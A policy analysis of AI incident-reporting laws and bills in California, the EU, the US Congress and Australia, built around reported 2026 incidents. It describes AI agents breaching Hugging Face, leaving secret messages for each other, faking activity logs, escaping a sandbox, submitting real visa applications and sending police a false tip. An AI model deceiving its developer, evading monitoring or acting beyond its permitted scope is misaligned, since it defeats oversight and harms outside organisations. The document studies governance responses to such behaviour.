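When Arnold and Llerena considered the question in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to solve the task. The evidence for deception is now stronger. In late August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent report on the agents' behaviour. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log that the developer uses for monitoring is deceptive by any ordinary definition.

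The breach probably isn't exempt just because it happened during an evaluation. SB 53 exempts evaluations only in its deception category, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". Mission Local's summary, that the law covers incidents outside an evaluation, makes the exemption sound broader than it is. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking skills in a controlled environment. As far as anyone outside the company knows, it did not set out to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

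The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena argue that the breach did limited damage, far short of the mass harm the Act is meant to address. They add that most improvements in a model's capabilities also make the possible consequences of its actions more serious. But one can reasonably argue that the breach meets the condition, because the Act requires the behaviour to demonstrate increased risk, not to cause great harm. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", and agents that escape their developer's control and attack another company display two of the three behaviours that the Act associates with catastrophe.

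The officials' conclusion was therefore defensible on 10 August, but METR's findings have since made it less clear-cut. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to settle such questions before it knows whether it must report, even though incident reporting is supposed to produce the information needed to settle them.

The same doubts would arise in New York and Illinois, because the RAISE Act and SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 at the time, but its leaders have since called for a stronger SB 53.

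California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). He is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants rather than the fines that SB 53 sets for failing to report. OpenAI says it investigated the breach, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards (NetNewsLedger, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

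### OpenAI's notice to the EU

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, mentions the notification but not its date or contents, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was fulfilling a legal duty or acting voluntarily.

Access to five datasets may not amount to serious harm to property under the AI Act. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and allows five days to report them. If this breach counted as one and OpenAI first reasonably suspected its agents' involvement on 20 July, the initial report was due by 25 July. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met that deadline without knowing the date of the notice.

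The AI Office's response is also unclear. GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Much less is documented about an OpenAI agent's access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California's complaint cites alleged incidents involving Australian government websites, but IBTimes UK's summary of the complaint doesn't date them. It is still unclear when the agent reached the portal, who noticed, when OpenAI told the Australian government, and how the government responded.

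SB 53 would not have covered mere access to the portal. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act places duties on those responsible for listed assets, not on a foreign company whose agent gets into one. This can leave nobody with both the knowledge and the duty to report. The developer may have logs of what its agent did but no obligation to share them, while the portal's operator can only report what it notices.

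### The three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The intrusions dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic appears to have found them in a review of test transcripts that it began in July, so the earliest may have gone unnoticed for about three months. It is unclear when Anthropic told the three organisations.

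Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these intrusions either. State breach-notification laws might have applied if the models exposed personal data, but too little is known to tell.

Anthropic later explained why such events happen in testing. Its public models have safeguards that block prohibited cyber activity in real time, but it reduces these safeguards for evaluators so that they can measure what the models can do. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, these evaluations also favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. A reporting rule that applied only once a company released a model would not cover this testing period.

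### The visa applications and the false police tip

Anthropic then extended its review to tests in which it had deliberately given models internet access. In late September it found that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found and used the real one. The State Department said all 20 applications were incomplete and that it processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

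Press accounts disagree about when the AI agent filed the visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), from a conservative outlet, cites a State Department official who dated 19 applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places both batches in 2026, with the single application first. The 19 applications went unnoticed for more than a year by the first account and for one to two months by the second, which matters for judging Anthropic's monitoring.

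Anthropic notified the State Department on 8 October, then informed the White House's Super Intelligence Force and published a report on 9 October. No known law required these disclosures. The task force responded to the report the same day by demanding immediate disclosure. The federal definition of a control incident followed a week later and is voluntary. Hoefer thinks it fits the visa applications well.

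The same report described a model that, on 18 July, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about it until then because the website that received the tip had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). They still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

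### Delays before discovery

The false tip has the most complete set of dates, so the table includes it alongside the four main cases.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | By Hugging Face, no later than 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face already knew of the breach | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
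| Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Three organisations | From April 2026 | By Anthropic, apparently in July | Unclear | 30 July |
| Visa applications | August 2025 or August 2026 (19); May 2026 (one) | By Anthropic, late September 2026 | 8 October | 9 October |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | By Anthropic, 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and another nine to tell the police. California's 15-day deadline would not have shortened either period had it applied. New York's 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the second period, by six days. Such deadlines start only at discovery, so they put little pressure on a company to look for incidents. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to look for them, but mainly in outside sources, where neither the visa applications nor the false tip would have appeared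 before October.

Faster detection is possible in at least some cases. California's complaint describes an OpenAI agent that escaped its sandbox during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, according to IBTimes UK, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

### Whether voluntary disclosure worked

Voluntary disclosure arguably worked in several of these cases. OpenAI went public the day after it identified its agents, sooner than any of the state laws would have required. It also brought in outside investigators and published a far more detailed account than SB 53 would require. Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed events that the victims had missed. Without that search, the Philadelphia police might never have learned that the tip in their spam records came from an AI model.

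Anthropic's October report is the better of the two examples. OpenAI had less choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and was investigating it. Outsiders have also found incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed. In September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. The research lab Transluce found a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents presumed to be linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

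The lawsuit suggests that voluntary disclosure may leave out many incidents. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told state investigators of more than 80. If so, the public had heard of about a third of them. NetNewsLedger cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 confirmed attacks on outside organisations, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. Still, the attorney general obtained that figure through an investigation, not through the state's reporting law.

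Companies that disclose voluntarily also decide how much outsiders can examine. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face breach with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their work explained much more about the agents' behaviour than about the company's. SB 53 could not have filled that gap because it does not require any investigation.

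harmoniousdiscourse, in *The Courtesy Regime*, a blog post on the Hugging Face breach, gives both companies credit for behaving well but objects that "Nothing required either company to say a word." This probably goes too far as a statement of law, since the EU's reporting duty had applied to OpenAI since August 2025 and may have covered the breach. It is a fair description of the American position. The authors of the California, New York and Illinois laws themselves turned to voluntary action in early September, when they asked AI companies to negotiate a safety pact with independent verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their explanation that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

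### Incidents that remain unknown

These cases cannot show how often agents get out of control, because they include only events that someone noticed and disclosed. Anthropic found more incidents each time it widened its search. A developer that kept poor logs, or never read them, could have had just as many incidents and would look safer. Companies may also have examined their test transcripts more closely this summer than their customers' activity, so the large number of known incidents in testing does not show that testing is more dangerous than public use.

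The cases also don't show whether developers have filed any reports under SB 53, because the Office of Emergency Services keeps those reports confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The office's first annual summary, due in 2027, should show whether it has received any reports, but it cannot include incidents that developers failed to notice or decided they did not have to report.

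## Which events should trigger a report?

A trigger is a condition under which a developer must report an event. Three of California's four triggers require harm, which is the main reason the breach of Hugging Face did not meet them. Several newer proposals drop that requirement, but they differ in what they replace it with.

### Six kinds of trigger

A hypothetical developer supplies a frontier model to hospitals and many other customers. Over one year it has six bad episodes, each suited to a different kind of reporting trigger.

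If an update made the model recommend slightly excessive drug doses for four days before anyone noticed, a harm trigger would catch the problem only if a patient fell seriously ill and someone traced the illness to the model. Harm triggers keep the number of reports low, since major harm was rare in the hospital data that Wei and Heim cite. But the first report comes after the first injury, and the developer has an incentive to dispute the cause, which is easy when the patients were already ill. Global Shield Australia, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, calls this kind of malfunction a "silent failure" in its *Submission to the Consultation on the Independent Review* (2025). An AI system can keep running while its outputs are subtly wrong, whereas ordinary software tends to crash visibly.

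A near-miss trigger would require reports of events that could have caused harm but did not. It would certainly cover an AI system that recommends ten times the right dose, if a doctor spots the error in time. It might also cover a case in which testers find, a week before release, that a new version has learned from corrupt hospital records, and the developer retrains it. Near misses show which safeguards are weak before anyone gets hurt, but they can be numerous and are easy to relabel. Developers discard bad data all the time, so a company that wanted to avoid a report could call its response to the corrupt records routine quality control, and that description would often be true.

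A security trigger requires a report when someone gains unauthorized access, such as an intruder who copies a model's weights. Security triggers are the easiest to apply, because the main question is whether someone had permission. A trigger limited to theft would produce very few reports, while one that covered every employee who opened a file after their access had lapsed would produce many more. A developer with poor access logs might never detect an event it should report. Security triggers also miss a rival that imitates the model by training on its answers, since the rival doesn't access the weights.

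A loss-of-control trigger is meant to cover events such as an agent leaving its test environment during a hacking test and reading files on another company's server, even if nobody is hurt. But it is hard to say when control has been lost. The developer could argue that the event was a configuration error because it had given the agent too many permissions. If minor episodes counted, one large developer might file dozens of reports, as the figures in California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggest. A model that helps a criminal exactly as he asks would not count as a loss of control, because it is under its user's control.

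A capability trigger would require a report if testers discovered that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, even if the developer added safeguards before release. The report would come before the model had done anything in the outside world. But this trigger depends entirely on testing, so a developer could avoid a report by not testing for the capability. The number of reports would depend on whether developers must report a capability again each time a new model has it.

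Finally, a faulty update takes the service down for nine hours, and the hospital tools that rely on it stop working. Staff fall back on paper and no patient is harmed. A disruption trigger would require a report if the outage were long enough or affected enough customers, and those thresholds largely determine how many reports arrive. A developer could try to stay below them by describing one long outage as several short ones. This trigger would not cover the dosing error, because the service never stopped.

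### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill would require frontier developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or copying of them;
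2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model;
4. a model's deception of its developer, under the same conditions and with the same exemption for evaluations as in California's SB 53.

Under the bill, only the trigger for catastrophic risk requires harm. California requires developers to report stolen weights and loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The bill's important change is to remove that condition, so a developer would have to report a foreign intelligence service's theft of its weights even if the thieves never used them.

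The bill does not define "loss of control", and this matters more once the trigger no longer requires an injury. The term could cover any agent that ignores an instruction for a minute, or only a model that its developer can't shut down. The narrower reading would exclude many of the incidents of 2026. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading control of such developer or a user", which suggests the broader reading but doesn't settle the question. The section on rulemaking doesn't require the Under Secretary to settle it either. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow".

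A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred, even if the developer was not yet certain. The June draft behind the bill allowed 15 days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If the Hugging Face breach counted as a loss of control, the bill would have required a report by 23 July at the latest, three days after OpenAI identified its agents as the probable source. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

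The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so a report that was 30 days late could cost $30 million. Unlike California's, this penalty also applies to smaller frontier developers. One weakness is that the Under Secretary may raise the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so the official could not extend the bill by regulation to an equally dangerous model built with less computing power.

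The bill as introduced would also bar states from imposing new substantive incident-reporting obligations on AI developers. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law this provision targets. Developers would have fewer deadlines to track, but states would find it harder to require reports of incidents that the federal triggers miss.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

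Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced a broader set of triggers a month earlier. His office's press release, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, argues that the United States has had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with advanced AI. None of the triggers in the US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) requires harm. A developer would have to report:

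- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems;
- theft of weights, unauthorised access to them, credible attempts at theft, and signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out;
- capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure;
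- evidence that a model, unprompted, can materially speed up AI research, if the developer believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety;
- capabilities that could help people make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that would otherwise be beyond them;
- near misses of any of these kinds.

The near-miss trigger applies only if an event was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and failed to happen for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. If thieves were about to copy a model's weights but gave up because their own equipment failed, that would count as a near miss. If the developer's safeguards stopped them, it would not, although it might still be reportable as an attempted theft. This condition spares developers from reporting every incident that their safeguards routinely prevent.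 But officials may not hear about a safeguard that only just worked, and developers have a reason to attribute lucky escapes to their safeguards.

Moran's exemption for evaluations is stricter than the one in the FRONTIER Act. A developer need not report evasive or deceptive behaviour if it arose solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. The exemption covers only this first trigger, so a developer would still have to report a weapons capability that testers deliberately set out to find.

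Developers would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that reportable activity has occurred. The Secretary of Commerce would have to set a faster procedure for imminent or ongoing risks of serious harm, and would have 48 hours after receiving such a report to inform ten congressional leaders. Those leaders would therefore hear of an urgent case within nine days of the developer recognising it, or sooner if the faster procedure shortened the seven-day deadline.

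The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers. Penalties reach $2 million for each day of a continuing violation.

### Where the two bills stand

Neither bill is law, and both will lapse if this Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027. Moran's bill, H.R. 9477, went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). By late August it had gained two Democratic cosponsors but had not come to a vote, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*.

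The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the same committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the wider package of AI bills might be ready for a floor vote in December. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her outline of 19 November would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that no bill text had followed a week later.

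The new majorities make some form of mandatory reporting more likely, but a Republican president could still veto it. Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create openings for legislation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Testing, internal use and near misses

GovAI's September brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The public learned of this year's incidents through channels other than mandatory reports, so GovAI infers that the existing requirements have important gaps. It also notes that even limited, voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons about building safer systems.

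The inference isn't conclusive, because the public would not have heard of confidential reports to California. But the state's decision on the Hugging Face breach is direct evidence of at least one gap.

A third bill shows why reporting rules need to be explicit about testing. Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed or stopped, and would require companies to report covered incidents within 15 days. But a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. It would probably not have covered the breach, which, as Broadband Breakfast points out, began inside a test with a model that OpenAI had not released.

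Some exemption for testing is reasonable, because evaluators provoke bad behaviour on purpose and a developer shouldn't have to file a report each time they succeed. But this justifies exempting only the behaviour the test was meant to provoke, and only while its effects stay inside the test environment. If an agent reaches a real company's servers, the company has the same problem whether the agent was on sale or under evaluation.

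The case for compulsory near-miss reporting is weaker, because nobody knows how many reports it would bring. A sensible compromise would be to require reports only of near misses that could have caused severe harm.

### Misuse and cyber incidents in Australia

Most of the triggers so far concern models that misbehave or are stolen. In December 2025, Global Shield Australia proposed one for misuse. It wants Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (SOCI Act) to cover frontier models once essential services depend on them. Providers would then have to notify the government when someone uses their system to cause serious harm, for instance by attacking critical infrastructure. In such a case the model may do what its user wants, so a trigger based on loss of control or deception would not apply. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of harm from misuse only if a catastrophic risk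 had materialised.

This proposal is difficult to apply because a provider can see the requests but often doesn't learn what resulted from them, and the victim has no access to the requests. A provider that monitored its customers less would also have less to report. The duty to report would work better if providers also had to check their logs when the police or a victim raises a plausible suspicion.

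The Australian government has proposed a narrower trigger. The SOCI Act already requires operators of critical infrastructure to report certain cyber security incidents, which it defines by unauthorised access, modification or impairment of computers and data. The Department of Home Affairs' *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026), a consultation paper, warns that this definition may create uncertainty when an automated system causes the damage and nobody can identify a person behind it. The paper's Measure 5 would make clear that such an event can still be a cyber security incident. It would also cover cases where an AI system that had permission to operate is compromised or manipulated, or becomes "materially uncontrolled", and cyber-related harm results.

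The department rejects a general reporting regime for AI incidents. Ordinary bugs, routine outages, configuration mistakes and model errors would not be reportable merely because AI was involved. The department wants to clarify and future-proof the Act so that it covers serious cyber incidents regardless of the technology behind them. To keep the burden low, it would retain the existing severity thresholds. Operators would mainly face one-off costs for training and new procedures. The department expects no harm to competition or innovation, provided that the definition remains confined to cyber security.

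These are good reasons to limit a cyber law to cyber security, but other AI failures may still need reporting. Measure 5 also leaves the duty to report with the operator, who may not have access to the developer's logs. The consultation closed on 31 July 2026, and the paper's proposals were not yet law.

### Four objections

The United States has already had a long dispute about when companies must report cyberattacks. In March 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The act left CISA to decide which companies to cover and what counts as substantial. CISA estimated that its proposed rule of April 2024 would cover more than 300,000 organisations. Business groups and some members of Congress objected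 that this was much too broad, and CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for a final rule.

One objection to the AI bills is that their terms are vague. Regulators can fill in the details later, but this can be slow. CISA had three and a half years to do so for CIRCIA and missed its deadline, while Moran's bill gives Commerce 180 days to decide which models to cover. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, developers would have to start reporting losses of control without an official definition. It would be better to put a definition in the bill, which could start from the one for control incidents that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October.

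Over-reporting is easier to manage for AI than it was for CIRCIA. CISA expected roughly 200,000 reports over about a decade, while the AI bills cover only companies that train the most advanced models. Officials could probably read several hundred reports a year from these companies. But triggers with no minimum severity could produce far more. Moran's bill covers behaviour suggesting that a model is attempting to "circumvent safeguards", and an agent working on a difficult task may try to get round an obstacle many times a day. If every attempt counted, one developer could owe thousands of reports. Developers could instead report minor events in regular batches and only serious ones by the short deadline. The batches would also show officials patterns among incidents that are individually too small to matter.

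Capability triggers could discourage testing, because a company that tests thoroughly will find more dangerous capabilities, and so file more reports, than one that barely tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) describes a softer alternative, in which developers voluntarily brief an agency on a novel capability or on early findings from their own testing. This removes the penalty for testing but lets developers decide whether to tell officials anything. A duty to test would be a better remedy, but Moran's bill contains none. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to assess whether their models have capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but would not require them to report a discovery as an incident. Combining a duty to test with a duty to report would give companies less reason to avoid testing. Protection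 for candid reports would also help.

The last objection is that reports could leak. An account of how a model helps to build a weapon would be valuable to a spy or a terrorist, and both bills would allow it to be shared. Moran's bill would require Commerce to inform congressional leaders and allow it to share reports with other agencies, while the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive them. Each bill also requires precautions against unauthorised disclosure. A simpler safeguard is to leave the dangerous technical details out of the report and let officials inspect them on the developer's premises. Officials need to know promptly only that the capability exists, how serious it is and what the developer has done about it. Moran's bill calls for a "detailed description of the activity", so Commerce would need to make clear in its guidelines that this does not include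 instructions for building a weapon.

### Six events under five rules

The table applies two sets of rules in force and three proposals to the imaginary developer's six episodes. It assumes that the agent did not deceive the developer, that nobody has yet traced an injury to the wrong doses, and that Commerce has designated the model under Moran's bill. The EU column includes the voluntary Code of Practice.

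| Event | California SB 53 | EU Article 55 and Code | FRONTIER Act (bill) | AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | SOCI Act with Measure 5 (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test agent enters another company's server and hurts nobody | No | Possibly, within 5 days | Probably, within 72 hours | Probably, within 7 days | Only if it affects critical infrastructure; the operator reports |
| An intruder copies the model's weights | No | Yes, if the breach is serious, within 5 days | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, within 7 days | Probably not |
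| Testers find a dangerous capability and the developer contains it | No | No | No | Yes, within 7 days | No |
| The model recommends slightly wrong doses for four days | No | Only if serious harm comes to light | Probably not | No | No |
| Testers find corrupted data before release | No | No | No | No | No |
| A nine-hour outage stops hospital tools | No | Probably not | No | No | No |

The rules differ most on the agent. California's applies only if there was deception or an injury. The FRONTIER Act applies if leaving a test environment counts as losing control, which is the natural reading. Moran's bill explicitly covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems. The developer might claim the exemption for evaluations, since it designed the test to elicit hacking, but it would have to show that the behaviour did not indicate what the model would do in deployment. That would be hard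 to argue after the agent had entered a real company's server. Under the EU's rules, reporting depends on whether the intrusion was a serious cybersecurity breach, and under Australia's, it depends on who owns the server.

A developer would have to report the theft of the copied weights under the Code and both federal bills even if no one had used them yet, whereas California requires a report only once someone has been injured. Early reporting is better because a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards and the developer cannot take the weights back. Australia's rule probably does not apply because the SOCI Act does not list AI models as assets. Global Shield Australia warns that even the data centres that train and host frontier models may fall outside it.

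Only Moran's bill covers the dangerous capability, since the other rules don't apply until something goes wrong. Officials might still learn of it from the regular summaries of risk from internal use that California requires. The FRONTIER Act would also require such summaries, and would make developers publish their risk assessments when they release a model. But a summary could arrive three months after the discovery and might include little about it.

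Only the EU's rules cover the wrong doses, and only if they cause serious harm. The American rules mainly cover catastrophes, security and control, and Measure 5 excludes model errors unrelated to cyber security. Even in the EU, the reporting period starts only when the developer has reason to suspect that its model was involved in serious harm. If the failure is silent, it could take the developer much longer than the four days the error lasted to have reason to suspect this.

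No rule covers the corrupted data. The near-miss trigger in Moran's bill does not apply, because the developer's own testers caught the problem and bad medical records are not among the dangers the bill lists. GovAI's recommendation might cover it, depending on how a legislature defined a near miss. Requiring a report of every such discovery would be excessive, but nobody has to warn other developers that bought the same records.

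The outage is a more surprising omission, because hospitals lost tools they were using. The EU requires reports of disruptions to critical infrastructure only if they are both serious and irreversible, and this service came back after nine hours. Measure 5 excludes routine outages, and the American rules target dangerous models rather than unreliable ones. Global Shield Australia suggests that operators of Australia's most important infrastructure, and eventually of all critical infrastructure, should report serious disruptions whatever the cause. The hospitals might then have to report the outage, but the developer, which knows why the update failed, would have to report it only if the Act also covered its model.

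## What should happen after a report is filed?

Current rules require very little after a developer files an incident report. California's SB 53 does not require an investigation. The EU's Code of Practice requires a root cause analysis, but the developer carries it out. Researchers have often neglected this stage too. Wei and Heim reviewed 30 articles on AI incident reporting, and 14 did not discuss what should follow a report.

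Aviation and nuclear power have decades of experience following up on incident reports. Someone has to assess the report, limit the damage, find the cause, make sure the company fixes it, and warn others who may have the same problem. The hardest choice is how far to punish a company for what it reports, because the threat of punishment can make companies more careful but also less frank.

### Seven design choices

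Wei and Heim describe a reporting system in terms of seven choices. They apply this framework to systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

| Choice | Options | What the nine industries suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Systems that pursue both goals are rare, because the goals call for opposite designs |
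| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties; companies or government agencies | Regulators usually run mandatory systems, while agencies that cannot punish anyone usually run systems for learning |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most systems do not take both safety and rights incidents |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses and harmful events often go to the same system; nuclear power and aerospace also seem to accept hazards |
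| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandates mostly cover severe harm, and voluntary systems collect the rest |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Individuals fear reprisals; mandatory systems for companies are mostly open or confidential |
| Action after the report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Local pesticide systems pass reports up to state and national ones |

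Companies have good reason not to join a voluntary reporting scheme run by a regulator that can fine them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government that wants both learning and accountability may need a separate system for each.

Their comparison doesn't weigh the costs of incident reporting against its benefits, so it cannot show that a reporting system for AI would be worth having. It also covers only the United States, and its focus on safety and rights makes it less useful for security incidents such as the theft of model weights.

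### Receipt and triage

Suppose a developer reports that one of its agents left a test environment and read files on another company's server. Whoever receives the report has to decide quickly whether anyone is still in danger and who else needs to know.

This is harder when there are many possible recipients. In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other, and Wei and Heim note that this fragmentation makes the data hard to combine. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center offers a better model. It takes reports of events as different as pollution and railway accidents at a single point of contact, then passes each to the responsible agency. A similar office for AI could send the agent's intrusion to CISA and a dangerous medical error to the drug regulator.

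The office should also accept reports from people other than developers. A study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft estimated that 91 per cent were reported to the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff submitted 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent that others had also reported.

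Ordinary users rarely go to the government. In a European Commission poll, 81 per cent of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and only 10 per cent told a public authority. A hospital that noticed an app giving wrong doses would probably complain to the company that sold it. Wei and Heim suggest that both app makers and model developers set up proper channels for such complaints.

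The most detailed proposal for what happens next comes from Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, deals only with extreme threats, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and loss of control. His regime has three phases:

1. **Preparation.** Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, supported by test results, that the model does not pose a national security risk. Any later event that weakens a claim in this document counts as an incident.
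2. **Rapid response.** The developer notifies a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency coordinates containment if necessary.
3. **Hardening defences.** The agency investigates the cause and can require every relevant developer to improve its security and safety procedures.

The national security case makes triage easier because officials can see which claim has failed. If a developer argued that its model was safe to release because nobody could get past its safeguards, and someone then gets past them, the report undermines the developer's main argument for release. It deserves attention even if the attacker achieved nothing else.

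Ortega acknowledges that a developer could make fewer claims to have fewer incidents to report. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He doesn't specify how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, so developers could still argue that an event doesn't count as an incident.

A bigger gap is that the regime covers only models the public can use. It would have missed the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases covering internal use as well, and the incidents of 2026 are a strong reason to require this.

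### Precedents in three industries

Ortega justifies each step by comparing it with US practice in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. The table gives his main examples. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates nuclear plants.

| Step | Nuclear power | Aviation | Dangerous biological research |
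|---|---|---|---|
| Define incidents in advance | Includes faults in backup safety systems, even if nobody needed them | Includes in-flight fires and crew members too ill to do their jobs | Includes any escape of an organism from containment, even if nobody falls ill |
| Notify quickly | Within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity | Immediately | Within 24 hours |
| Contain the damage | Partial evacuation about 56 hours after the Three Mile Island accident | The FAA closed US airspace during the attacks of September 2001 | No laboratory case; Singapore's quarantines during the 2003 SARS outbreak are the nearest |
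| Investigate | Investigators interview staff and read operating logs | The NTSB visits the site, reads flight and maintenance records and interviews staff | Federal inspectors can enter certain laboratories without warning |
| Require improvements | Fire safety rules after the Browns Ferry fire; resident inspectors after Three Mile Island | Reinforced cockpit doors after September 2001; 1,500 flying hours for co-pilots after a 2009 crash | None cited |

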